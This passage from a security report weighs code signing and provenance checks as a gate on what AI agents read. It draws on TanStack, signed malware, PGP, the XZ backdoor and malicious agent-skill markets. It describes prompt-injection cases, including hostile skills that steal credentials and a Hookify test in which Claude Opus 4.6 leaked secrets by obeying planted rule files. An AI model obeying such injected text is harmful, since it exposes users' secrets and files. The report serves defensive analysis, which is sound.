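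Outside researchers spotted the attack within about 20 minutes, partly because the malicious code broke the project's automated tests. TanStack later acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Several reports said the hostile packages had "Level 3" provenance, the highest build level in a widely used standard, but SLSA, the project that maintains the standard, says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. One of them, Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, attributes the Level 3 description to the security company StepSecurity. If that description were correct, the best available provenance would have failed.

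| Build level | What it requires | Effect on the TanStack attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be easy to forge | None |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | None, because the attackers used the real service |
| 3 | Builds also cannot affect one another or reach the keys that sign the record | Blocks the route the attackers took |

SLSA has an interest in showing that its standard did not fail, but its published requirements support the correction. Level 3 does not let a build access signing secrets or tamper with files that another build will use. TanStack's release system allowed both. The attestations were valid and correctly named the project and its release process, but they could not show that someone else's code was running inside that process.

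An attestation requirement would have stopped the malicious Nx and Cline releases but not the TanStack ones, because TanStack's attackers had taken over the build system. Requiring Level 3 would have blocked the malicious TanStack versions, but also every legitimate package that relied on npm's built-in scheme.

Even Level 3 does not establish that the source code is harmless, so Amazon's official release with a hostile prompt could have met it. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by building with a shared set of instructions that they did not write. This protects users from a mistake like TanStack's but requires them to trust whoever controls those instructions.

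SLSA suggests some checks that do not depend on the attestation. Both release runs that published hostile packages failed, so an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Users can also get packages from an independent organisation that rebuilds them from source on its own machines. TanStack's source code was clean, so a separate build would not have contained the attackers' additions.

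### How much malware has a valid signature

Kim and colleagues made the first systematic study of signed malware. They started with antivirus reports on 1,053,114 signed malicious files and selected a smaller group of certificates to investigate. They concluded that the keys for 72 certificates had probably been stolen and that certificate authorities had issued another 27 to people impersonating real companies. Eight companies confirmed that their keys had been stolen, and five of them had not previously known.

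One family of malware spread much as the SolarWinds backdoor did. It infected developers' computers and copied itself into programs that the developers then signed. From 180 of these computers, it could reach 93,016 others.

Many signatures on malware are fakes. An attacker can copy a signature from a legitimate program and attach it to a malicious one. A proper check rejects the copy because the hashes don't match. But Kim and colleagues found that this trick could cause 34 antivirus products to stop detecting known malware, because they counted a signature in a program's favor without verifying it properly.

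The newest and largest study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,216,113 signed malicious files for Windows. More than half were adware and other programs that users don't want. The rest were malware in the strict sense, such as programs that steal data or lock files for ransom.

| Signature on the file | Malware | Unwanted programs |
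|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 1,092,762 (82%) | 194,353 (10%) |
| Made with a certificate from a public authority | 228,206 (17%) | 1,685,767 (89%) |
| Made with a certificate from an untrusted source | 9,872 (1%) | 5,163 (0.3%) |

A correct signature check would reject the files in the first and last rows. The remaining 228,206 malware files have certificates from public authorities, and Windows presents them to users as the work of a verified developer.

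Zhao and colleagues could not determine how the makers of about 95 percent of the signed malware files got their certificates. They traced 7,010 of the other files to stolen keys, 2,933 to criminals who had used a real company's or person's identity, and 1,071 to invented companies. Because most files remain unexplained, these counts don't show which method is the most common. The three groups together had four times as many files in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years.

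Attackers can also buy certificates. By 2018, malware authors could get them from a stable underground market, and many wanted them to get past the warnings that Windows shows for unfamiliar programs. In 2019, researchers at the security company Chronicle used strict criteria and counted 3,815 signed malware samples from a single year, according to Duo's *Attackers are signing malware with valid certificates*. *P wave of malicious code signing* reports that criminals now use signed malware, once associated with governments, in mass attacks.

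Some buyers prepare for revocation by getting several certificates under the same name or slightly different ones. If an authority revokes one certificate, the attacker can sign with another. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 such groups of certificates, some with names altered to look the same to a human reader, and documented 315 cases of malware that avoided revocation by switching certificates. The same trick could work against a document gate that identifies publishers by name, which is another reason to store their keys.

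### Revocation that comes late

SolarWinds took 86 days to get its certificate revoked, which is quick for code signing. Symantec described a group of spies that had used certificates stolen from two companies for about a year each, from 2014 to June 2015. Neither company knew of the theft, so neither had asked for revocation. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of abused certificates remain a threat for more than 5.6 years after someone first signs malware with them.

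Part of the reason is that signatures on software, like those on documents, have to outlast the certificate. Publishers therefore get a trusted timestamp that shows when they signed a file. If the authority later revokes the certificate, it chooses a date from which the revocation applies, and earlier signatures remain valid:

issue date ≤ signing date < revocation date

Suppose a thief steals a publisher's key in March and signs malware in April. The publisher discovers the theft in September, and the authority revokes the certificate from that month. The April malware still passes the signature check, because its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date. The authority could backdate the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, but this would also invalidate every honest program the publisher had signed with it. To choose a date in between, the authority has to know when the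 theft happened, and the publisher may not know.

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that certificate authorities set the wrong revocation dates, which left signed malware valid after revocation. Some computers also never received notice of a revocation and kept accepting the certificate. According to the slides for the paper, two thirds of the compromised certificates in the group's earlier study had not been revoked.

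Zhao and colleagues report that, in their data, certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56 percent of the certificates that signed malware. This figure may understate how well the authorities respond to abuse, because it may include certificates whose signatures attackers copied from honest programs. In those cases, the program's publisher still has sole control of the key, and revoking its certificate would punish the wrong party.

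If someone stole GPO's key, the tax office would face the same choice of dates, unless it had already stored hashes of the genuine notices.

### Attacks that signing prevented

These cases and studies record attacks in which hostile code carried a signature. To measure how much signing helps, one would need a different number:

attacks prevented = attacks that would have succeeded without the check − attacks that succeeded with it

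Investigators can count some of the attacks that used malware with valid signatures. Nobody has a count of the attacks that signature checks stopped, because an attacker who gives up when a program fails the check leaves little evidence. The number of known failures therefore doesn't show what share of attacks the checks stop.

Security companies' reports of their own successes are hard to assess. Bit9's *The Future of Cybersecurity* (August 2012) stated that Bit9 was the only company to have stopped both Flame and the malware used to break into the security company RSA. That may well be true, but by then hackers had been signing malware with Bit9's own key for more than three weeks without the company's knowledge.

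Attackers' behaviour is better evidence that the checks have some effect. Criminals pay for certificates, and Hidden Lynx apparently broke into a security company to get a signature. They would have had little reason to do this if unsigned malware worked just as well. The 1,092,762 malware files with invalid signatures also suggest that most malware authors who want a valid one can't easily get it. However, Windows often lets a user dismiss the warning and run the program anyway, so many of those files may still have done damage. A strict gate should stop more of them because it doesn't give the user that choice.

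The count of failures is also incomplete. Five of the eight publishers who confirmed a theft to Kim and colleagues learned of it from the researchers, and other thefts have presumably gone unnoticed. The record therefore shows which kinds of failure are possible, but the tax office can't use it to calculate a failure rate and estimate its own risk.

### What applies to text that agents read

Windows accepts any publisher that a certificate authority has approved, so a criminal can pass the check with a bought certificate. If the tax office approves only a few named publishers, its gate will reject a certificate issued to an invented company. This could exclude most of the validly signed malware in the studies, although nobody knows how much of it was signed with stolen keys.

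A short list of approved publishers would not have prevented the four main cases, because Realtek, JMicron, Bit9, SolarWinds and TanStack were genuine publishers that a careful operator might have approved. Publishers of documents can fail in the same ways. For example, an agency may approve a notice, which software then converts to a PDF and a server signs automatically. An attacker who controls the conversion software can add a sentence between approval and signing, as the SolarWinds attackers did with code.

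But this kind of tampering is easier to catch in text. A build system changes source code so thoroughly that SolarWinds has to build its programs three times to check the result. Turning a notice into a signed PDF shouldn't change its words, so the agency can extract the text from the PDF, including any hidden text, and compare it with the version it approved. The check is only useful if it runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control.

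Hostile text is also harder to hide for long than malware. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months inside a file that people cannot read. Anyone can read a Federal Register notice, and a sentence telling AI systems to email taxpayers' files would look very odd in one. But only someone who knew the right amount would spot a deduction that was wrong by a few hundred dollars.

Malware is a poor guide to how often a signed injection would succeed. A hostile program does what its author intended whenever a computer runs it under the right conditions, but an injected instruction works only if the model obeys it, and leading models now usually refuse. Malware is a better guide for false facts, which can work without the model obeying an instruction. The comparison applies directly to the tools and skills that operators install for their agents, since many of these contain ordinary code.

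Malicious text is easier to remove than malicious software. SolarWinds' customers had to replace a program that had broad access to their networks, then find out whether the attackers had used it to reach other systems. The tax office can delete a fake notice from its collection in seconds, but it would still have to find the summaries its system had generated from the notice, any resulting entries in the assistant's memory, and the taxpayers who had received an answer based on it.

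## What happened when users vouched for each other's keys

Browsers and Windows rely on certificate authorities to confirm who owns a key. PGP, an encryption and signing program that Phil Zimmermann published in 1991, left this job to its users. A user who has checked that a key belongs to a friend signs it, and other people can rely on that signature. PGP users call the resulting network the web of trust. A signature gate could use such a network to approve authors whom no authority certifies, such as volunteers who write software documentation.

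### What Bob's signature tells Alice

Suppose Alice receives a document with a signature from Carol, whom she has never met. Alice has met Bob, checked his key and signed it. Bob has done the same for Carol. Alice's software can therefore follow a chain from her own key to Carol's:

Alice's key → Bob's key → Carol's key

Bob's signature counts only if Alice has told her software that she trusts Bob to check identities. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that this trust can be full or marginal. One signature from a fully trusted person makes Carol's key valid. If Alice trusts Bob only marginally, the key also needs signatures from two other marginally trusted people. GnuPG, a free program for using PGP keys, ignores chains of signatures longer than five steps by default.

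"Valid" here means only that the key belongs to the person named on it. Alice has to settle several other matters herself.

| What Alice wants to know | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this Bob's key? | Her own check |
| Does Bob check identities carefully? | Her own judgement of Bob |
| Is this Carol's key? | Bob's signature, if she trusts his checks |
| Does Carol check identities carefully? | Her own judgement of Carol |
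| Is Carol's document honest? | Nothing in the web of trust |

If Bob signs Carol's key and Carol signs Dave's, Bob's signature gives Alice no reason to accept Dave's key. In the logic of Burrows and colleagues, the web of trust can establish that Carol said something, but not that she has authority over what she said.

Long chains are also weaker than short ones. As an illustration, suppose that each signature has a 5 percent chance of being on an impostor's key. The chance that all five signatures in a chain are right is

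0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Requiring three signers helps if they make mistakes independently. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, all three are wrong in only one case in a thousand. But their mistakes may not be independent, since one good forged passport might fool all three.

### Look-alike keys

A PGP key's fingerprint is a string of 40 characters computed from the key. Few people can remember one, so many used only the last eight characters, called the short key ID. Some put this ID on their social media profiles for others to check.

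There are about 4.3 billion possible short IDs, too few to prevent deliberate matches. In 2014, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson reported in Evil32's *Check Your GPG Fingerprints* that a graphics card could produce a key with any chosen short ID in four seconds. At that speed, matching a particular 16-character ID would take 2³² times as long, or about 544 years, and matching a full fingerprint is far from feasible. Klafter and Swanson made a look-alike with the same short ID for every key in the "strong set", the large group in which chains of signatures connect each key to all the others. They published the look-alikes as a warning, and someone else later uploaded them to the public key servers, where people look up each other's keys.

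In June 2016, *Stop it with those short PGP key IDs!* (Wolf, 2016) described what seemed to be the first hostile case. A developer called Gustavo learned of a key in his name that he had not made. It had the same short ID as his real key, and both appeared to be signed by the same three people, because the signers' short IDs matched too. Enrico Zini, who had found the fake key, then tried a public service that searches for chains of signatures between two keys. The service looked keys up by short ID even when the user entered full fingerprints, and it showed three false chains from Wolf's key to the fake one.

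Two months later, fake keys turned up for Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and other well-known developers. The Register's *PGP admins* (2016) repeats an estimate of 20,000 fakes from a single tweet. Torvalds called short IDs "completely useless" in an email quoted in VICE's *Wave of Spoofed Encryption Keys Shows Weakness in PGP Implementation*. Swanson recognised at least some of the keys as his project's copies and issued revocations for them. None of these accounts identifies anyone the fakes deceived.

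The web of trust still worked, at least for people who used it fully. Simon Richter pointed out on a Debian mailing list that his software found a chain to a colleague's real key and none to the fake, because nobody he trusted had signed any of the copies. Signatures among the 20,000 fakes could not change this. But Klafter and Swanson noted that people often skipped the web of trust because it was complicated. A gate that stores whole public keys avoids confusing a fake key with the real one, provided nobody approves a key by comparing a shortened ID.

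### A flood of junk signatures

Anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key on the public key servers. Users needed this to vouch for each other, but it also let strangers attach as many worthless signatures as they wanted.

In June 2019, someone did this to several people who worked on PGP software. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, one of the victims, described the effects in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*. His key had grown to 17 megabytes, with about 55,000 junk signatures. GnuPG, in its usual setup, could no longer import it from the servers. On a computer that already had the key, checking one of his signatures on software took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of well under a second. Robert J. Hansen, whose key had more than twice as many junk signatures, knew of three affected people by June 30.

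The attackers had made genuine signatures too slow to check and had blocked updates, without forging anyone's signature or stealing a key. If Gillmor had revoked his key, a user whose software could not import it would not have found out.

Gillmor recommended a new key server that distributed revocations and key changes but not other people's signatures. Leaving out the signatures stopped the flooding, but it also meant users could no longer vouch for each other's keys through that server. The operators of the existing servers had discussed the weakness for at least a year, but no single operator could easily fix it because all the servers had to apply the same filters to stay synchronised.

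If the tax office's gate fetched keys from a public server each time it checked a document, an attacker could stop the office from reading a publisher's notices without getting past the gate. The office can avoid this by keeping its own copies of the keys and accepting changes to a key only from its owner.

### The signatures nobody could check

PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, for years let authors upload a PGP signature with each package. It stopped accepting them in May 2023, and *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) gave the results of an audit of the previous three years.

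Package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 different keys. About 30 percent of the keys were not on any of the major public key servers, so users would have had trouble checking signatures made with them. Nearly half of the rest were unusable because they had expired or had never been properly tied to an identity. That left about 385 keys, 36 percent of the total, that anyone could meaningfully check. Even if those 385 keys had made all 50,000 signatures, those signatures would have covered only 0.3 percent of the files uploaded in that period.

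Usage had also fallen. A participant in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion on the Python forum, recalled finding signatures on 4 percent of uploads in 2016. PyPI had encouraged the decline by removing signatures from its web pages, so the figures don't show how many authors would sign if a registry promoted signing. But some signatures were useful. In the same discussion, a contributor to OpenStack, a large set of cloud-computing projects, said that the people who repackaged its software knew where to find its signatures and relied on them to detect tampering.

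Signing at PyPI failed mostly through neglect. An author could upload a signature from an unknown or expired key without an error message, and few users tried to check signatures. A strict gate would have exposed the problem on its first day by rejecting almost everything. Python's developers have since turned to sigstore, a signing system that, according to LWN, replaces the web of trust with central authorities.

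### Debian's developers

Debian is a free Linux-based operating system that volunteers around the world have maintained since 1993. Wolf thinks it is probably the project that relies most on PGP. A developer signs each package before uploading it, and Debian's servers check the signature against the project's keyring, a list of its developers' keys.

Developers meet at conferences, compare fingerprints and sign each other's keys. Wolf's slides *Learning from our keyring* report that between 82 and 89 percent of the keys in Debian's keyring belong to the strong set, meaning that they are connected to the wider web of trust through people who have vouched for their owners. That proportion stayed stable over the period Wolf studied. At PyPI, by comparison, almost a third of the keys could not be found.

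Debian has some advantages over PyPI that have little to do with cryptography. Its members share a project and have a reason to keep their keys in order, since an expired key stops them from uploading anything. Many of them know each other, so they are likely to question a stranger using a colleague's name. When the flooding began, Hansen (2019) wrote in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that he was very worried about people with less technical knowledge, but not about the Linux kernel developers, whom he described as skilled and close-knit.

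Debian also decides for itself who may upload packages. Signatures on a new member's key are evidence of identity, but they give no right to publish unless the project adds the key to its list. The list is public, so anyone can check who uploaded a package. A participant in *PEP 458*, another discussion on the Python forum, added that Debian had begun to require packages to be built on its own machines before they could enter the next release, so users no longer had to trust a program compiled on a volunteer's laptop.

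A group of government agencies could run its gate the same way. Staff who know each other could confirm new keys in person, and a named official could approve each key for particular subjects. This would be much harder for public comments to the tax office, because most commenters have no connection to anyone on its staff.

### The maintainer who planted a backdoor

XZ Utils is a small set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. During 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Investigators now think these accounts were part of the plot. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

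On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, and an updated version followed on March 9. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the attackers run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. It ran only commands signed with the attackers' own key, a signature gate that kept others from using it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He announced it on March 29, 2024, less than five weeks after the first hostile release. By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of Debian, Fedora and several other systems, but not Debian's stable version, which most servers use.

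A signature check on the hostile release would have correctly reported a good signature from Jia Tan, who had used the same key to sign earlier, harmless releases. The project accepted that key. Key pinning would also have passed the release. Debian's own gate would have passed it too, because an honest Debian developer had signed the package that contained it. The participant in *PEP 458* had described Debian's efforts to check the original authors' signatures more often, but those checks would only have confirmed that Debian had received exactly what Jia Tan published.

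Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A rule that maintainers must meet in person might have discouraged the attackers, or it might have led them to send someone with a convincing passport. Collin could not have learned that person's intentions even from a genuine passport. He was misled by better evidence, which was more than two years of good work.

Requiring Collin's signature as well might have helped, but only if he had examined the whole release. Part of the hostile code was in the downloadable release but not in the public source code, so comparing the two could have raised suspicion. The rest was in the public source, disguised as test data. An independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack attack, but here it might have reproduced the backdoor if it had started from the published release.

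For the tax office, the equivalent would be an employee at an approved agency who writes accurate notices for two years and then inserts a false one. The gate would admit every notice, including the false one. Checking the notice against other sources, or limiting what the assistant may do, could still reduce the harm.

### Stars and downloads in the skill markets

Skills for AI agents now come from public markets, where vouching is much more casual. Users see a skill's download count, star count and publisher. In PGP, Alice chooses whose judgement to trust, whereas a market's counts add up the actions of strangers, and anyone who can create many accounts can inflate them.

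ClawHub is the public market for skills that work with OpenClaw, the agent that a hostile release of Cline had installed on developers' machines. In early February 2026, Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported an audit of every skill on ClawHub. Of 2,857 skills, 341 were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign. They typically looked like tools for summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency. Their instructions had the user first install an extra program, which stole passwords and wallets.

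According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers had also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. Publishing a skill required only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old. By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Later scans found a smaller share of malicious skills in a much larger market.

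| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| February 16 | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| April 20 | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

These counts used different methods, so the decline is only a rough indication. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender count that put the early share at about 17 percent. The April figure, from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), includes only skills that an automated search selected and people then confirmed, so it leaves out any the search missed.

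In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined 65,175 ClawHub skill listings from June and found that 78 percent had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85 percent of the skills they could read contained text suggesting that they used sensitive abilities, such as running commands or reaching the network. Downloads were also a poor predictor of which skills would stay on the market. The skills that stayed tended to have fewer downloads than the others in the first comparison and more in the second.

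Genuine popularity can also mislead. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes an August 2026 report by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied useful skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. As with XZ, people had vouched for an earlier version.

### What review and signing changed

Review did remove malicious skills, though removal doesn't help users whose passwords a skill has already stolen. Of the 627 malicious skills that researchers confirmed in April, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records on July 15, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. The two publishers responsible for most of the 627 had lost all their malicious listings.

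Automated checks before installation are less reliable. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) lists the checks ClawHub uses, which include several judgements by a language model and a scan by VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then compared the reviewers' findings with those results.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
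|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Fixed rules applied to the files | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so these are not detection rates for malware. Part of the disagreement is about what a scanner should flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives the example of a skill openly presented as a way to get around websites' bot defences. It contained no malware, but a marketplace might reasonably refuse to list it.

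Passing a scan can give users false confidence. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill that a security firm published in June 2026, which passed the scanners and reportedly reached 26,000 agents. In November, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reported that a malicious skill was still on another market with three security audits marked as passed. That skill was part of a campaign whose packages included a genuine program with a valid signature, which loaded the attackers' own file. Checking only the signed program would have approved the package, so a gate has to cover every file.

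Signing did not help stop the ClawHub campaign, because no market tied skills to verified identities. Requiring a signature alone would have changed little, since the people behind the twelve accounts could have generated twelve keys. A short list of approved publishers would have excluded all twelve, along with nearly everyone else on ClawHub. Checking the extra program might also have protected some Mac users. Koi found the Mac version had no Apple developer certificate, so a computer that ran only certified developers' programs would have blocked it.

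Signatures would help most against impostors. In June 2026, other publishers were using names on ClawHub that began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treats this practice as a danger to the software supply chain. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that the security company Manifold found 23 such items among 1,508, with no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed the items within two days. If users' software had required OpenClaw's own signature for anything under OpenClaw's name, it would have rejected the impostors before anyone noticed them.

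## How much of what agents read is signed, and what the check costs

A signature gate fully blocks outsiders only if it rejects everything unsigned. An operator can keep to that rule only if the agent can do its work with signed content alone, and in most places publishers sign very little.

### Software packages

The best figures are for software packages, because public registries show which releases have provenance attestations. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, and the main Rust and Ruby registries. Around May 2026, 2.0 to 6.6 percent of these releases had an attestation or a similar record, depending on the registry.

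Actively maintained packages are more likely to have signed provenance. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. On npm, 51.4 percent of the popular packages and 25.9 percent of a random selection had signed provenance. On PyPI the share was about 40 percent, in a sample that favoured frequent publishers.

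Agents mostly install popular packages, so the higher figures may seem more relevant. But one package usually brings in others, and a strict gate would refuse the whole installation if any of them lacked provenance. If each package had a 51.4 percent chance of having it, independently of the rest, a set of ten would pass about once in 800 attempts:

0.514¹⁰ ≈ 0.0013

Real packages are not independent, since one project often publishes several, so the true rate is probably higher.

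Package authors sign far more when a registry requires it or the release system does it for them. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a signature on every file, and 99 percent of the packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples had one. On PyPI, the old PGP signatures covered about 0.3 percent of files. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 20 percent of the year's uploads came through trusted publishing, in which an automated release system proves its identity without a stored password. According to Sigstore, projects that combine trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub release tool produce attestations by default.

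### News images

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to images and video. The records, called content credentials, describe where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the standard's designers did not intend it to establish whether content is authentic, and that its signatures can leave part of a file unprotected.

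IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, scans news sites every month for these credentials, checking the main image from up to 20 recent articles per site (*About Metawatch*). On November 1, 2026, *Metawatch* found them on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54 percent) from 477 publishers in 122 countries. Some of the other images may have been signed but lost their credentials before publication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them.

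Even the signed images would rarely pass a gate that accepted only news publishers' keys. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* describes the 15 signed images IPTC found in July 2026. Thirteen had valid signatures, one had been altered after signing, and one had an expired certificate. The signing certificates belonged to OpenAI (six images), IPTC itself (four), Adobe (three) and Canva (two), so except on IPTC's own images, the signatures identified a software company rather than the newsroom.

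A few news organisations have begun to sign their own work. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening television bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC calls it the first news provider to do so routinely. The signatures cover the video files, so they don't help an agent that reads the broadcaster's articles.

### Tools and skills

Nobody seems to have measured what share of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, have verified signatures, but it is probably close to zero. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or protect their descriptions from changes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that public servers don't publish signed statements about themselves, so an operator has to sign its own record of the servers it accepts.

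The nearest available measurement comes from Island, a security company that scanned 33,563 MCP server builds. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 92 percent of the packages with an identifiable owner had no link to an organisation that GitHub had verified. GitHub's verification only confirms that an organisation controls a web domain, so the figure does not measure how many packages are signed.

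Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that MCP servers would need a code signature to appear in Windows 11's registry of MCP servers, and could not change their tool descriptions while running. Microsoft's documentation still describes the registry as a prerelease product. The marketplace for Claude Code plug-ins had no code signing or central review in August 2026, according to Red Hat (2026). Someone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever its developer's main branch contains at that moment.

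The chip company NVIDIA has gone further with skills. In June 2026 its public catalogue listed 110 skills for 24 products, each with a signature covering the whole folder. An automated process drops unsigned skills, although the catalogue records a temporary exception for some simulation skills that staff added by hand. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 170,226 skills on a single marketplace in February, about 1,500 for every signed skill in NVIDIA's catalogue.

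NVIDIA leaves users to check the signature as a separate step, which they can easily weaken. The catalogue's sample command ignores unsigned files, so the check would succeed even if someone added a hostile file to the folder after signing. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check that would fail in that case. It also directs users to download the certificate from the same GitHub project as the skills. Anyone who took over that project could replace both, so an operator should get the certificate once, confirm it some other way, and keep a copy.

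### Web pages, email and office documents

There seem to be no comparable figures for ordinary web text, email or office documents, so an operator has to measure its own collection. It needs to count how many questions the signed files can answer, not how many files are signed, because even a large number of signed files doesn't help when the answer is on an unsigned page.

The tax office could instead take 200 past questions, remove the unsigned documents, and have staff judge how many the assistant still answers correctly.

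### Machine time and staff time

An ordinary computer can check one signature in about a millisecond and 10,000 in about ten seconds, plus the time it takes to hash the files. Related checks can take longer, but even a Raspberry Pi recomputed the search data for 950 passages in about a minute.

Rebuilding software from its source takes more work and often fails. A rebuild would have exposed the TanStack attack, but Solarin and colleagues found that automatic rebuilding finished for only 50.9 percent of npm packages without attestations. Of the completed rebuilds, 52.9 percent matched the published version apart from harmless differences, so the check confirmed about 27 percent of the packages. A person would have to investigate the rest or accept them unconfirmed.

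Most of the cost of a gate is staff time. Someone has to decide which publishers to approve and for which subjects, then review material before signing it. In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, signing is the seventh of eight steps. Before that, the skill's author writes a set of test tasks, software scans the skill for hidden instructions and other dangers, agents attempt the tasks with and without the skill, and someone records its owner, purpose and risks. NVIDIA warns that "signing does not prove a skill is safe", so a signature's value depends on how well the earlier steps were done.

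AI makes it harder for reviewers to keep up. Red Hat observes that developers can now produce code in minutes that used to take an afternoon, but someone still has to read it. It recommends one reviewer besides the author for every change, and two for sensitive files. Automatic tools catch many problems in code, but Red Hat knows of none that reliably catches a few hostile sentences in a 200-line skill written in ordinary English.

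Replacing keys also takes time. If the tax office approved 50 publishers and each changed its key every two years, staff would have to confirm about 25 new keys a year. A badly designed rule can add many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested one that raised an alarm whenever any detail of a package's signing identity changed. It flagged 75.8 percent of the packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the identity included the branch or version name. Ignoring that name cut the share to 13.9 percent. Publishers can help by listing their current keys. Apache, a large group of open-source projects, had already listed 29 of the 30 new keys that set off alarms on its packages.

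### What people do when a rule blocks something they need

Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker provenance than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that had turned the rule on, and 37.1 percent of them exempted at least one release.

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One security fix caused 14 of the 16 blocks. A maintainer of the semver package published it by hand in July 2023, without the provenance that newer versions had. pnpm reported the fix as a possible takeover, and 994 projects exempted that version by name.

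Exempting a single version of a package is fairly safe because the rule still applies to everything else, but 290 projects exempted whole packages. In March 2026, an attacker with a stolen account published two malicious versions of the popular package axios. The rule would have blocked both, but it also blocked a genuine version that the maintainers had published by hand. A developer who exempted all of axios to install that version would have let the malicious versions in.

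Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from stolen-account attacks. The provenance rule flagged 17 of them, while waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36, because registries usually removed the malicious releases within hours. The delay might work less well for documents, since a wrong tax figure is harder to notice than a program that steals passwords.

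People can also approve more than they intend. Red Hat describes Hookify, a plug-in in Anthropic's official Claude Code marketplace, which treated rule files in a project's folder as trusted instructions. When the security firm Pluto Security tested it with hostile files, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked secrets every time. Anthropic said the plug-in was working as designed, because the user had agreed to trust the folder. A tax officer who approves a folder of correspondence could approve a stranger's instructions in the same way, without reading them.

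### The tax office's questions, with invented numbers

Suppose the tax assistant receives 1,000 questions a week. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the answer depends on | Questions a week | Staff time to review and sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed notices and publications only | 600 | None |
| Unsigned guidance on web pages | 250 | 10 changed pages at 20 minutes each, or 3.3 hours a week |
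| A taxpayer's own email | 150 | 150 emails at 5 minutes each, or 12.5 hours a week |

A strict gate lets the assistant answer 60 percent of the questions. If the guidance consists of 50 web pages, staff can review and sign them all in about 17 hours, then spend 3.3 hours a week on changes. Signing the guidance raises the share of questions the assistant can answer to 85 percent, and each reviewed page can be used to answer many questions.

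Reviewing emails is much less worthwhile, because each review covers only one email. It takes 650 hours a year, and an officer who has just read an email carefully could often answer it. Suppose 100 of the year's 7,800 emails are hostile, and the model obeys 2.87 percent of the hostile emails it reads, the failure rate implied by OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol. Without review, about three attacks succeed each year. If reviewers miss one hostile email in ten, ten reach the model and about 0.3 attacks are expected to succeed. The 650 hours of review therefore prevent fewer than three successful attacks a year. That may be worthwhile if each attack could expose thousands of files, but limiting what the assistant can send would probably take less time.

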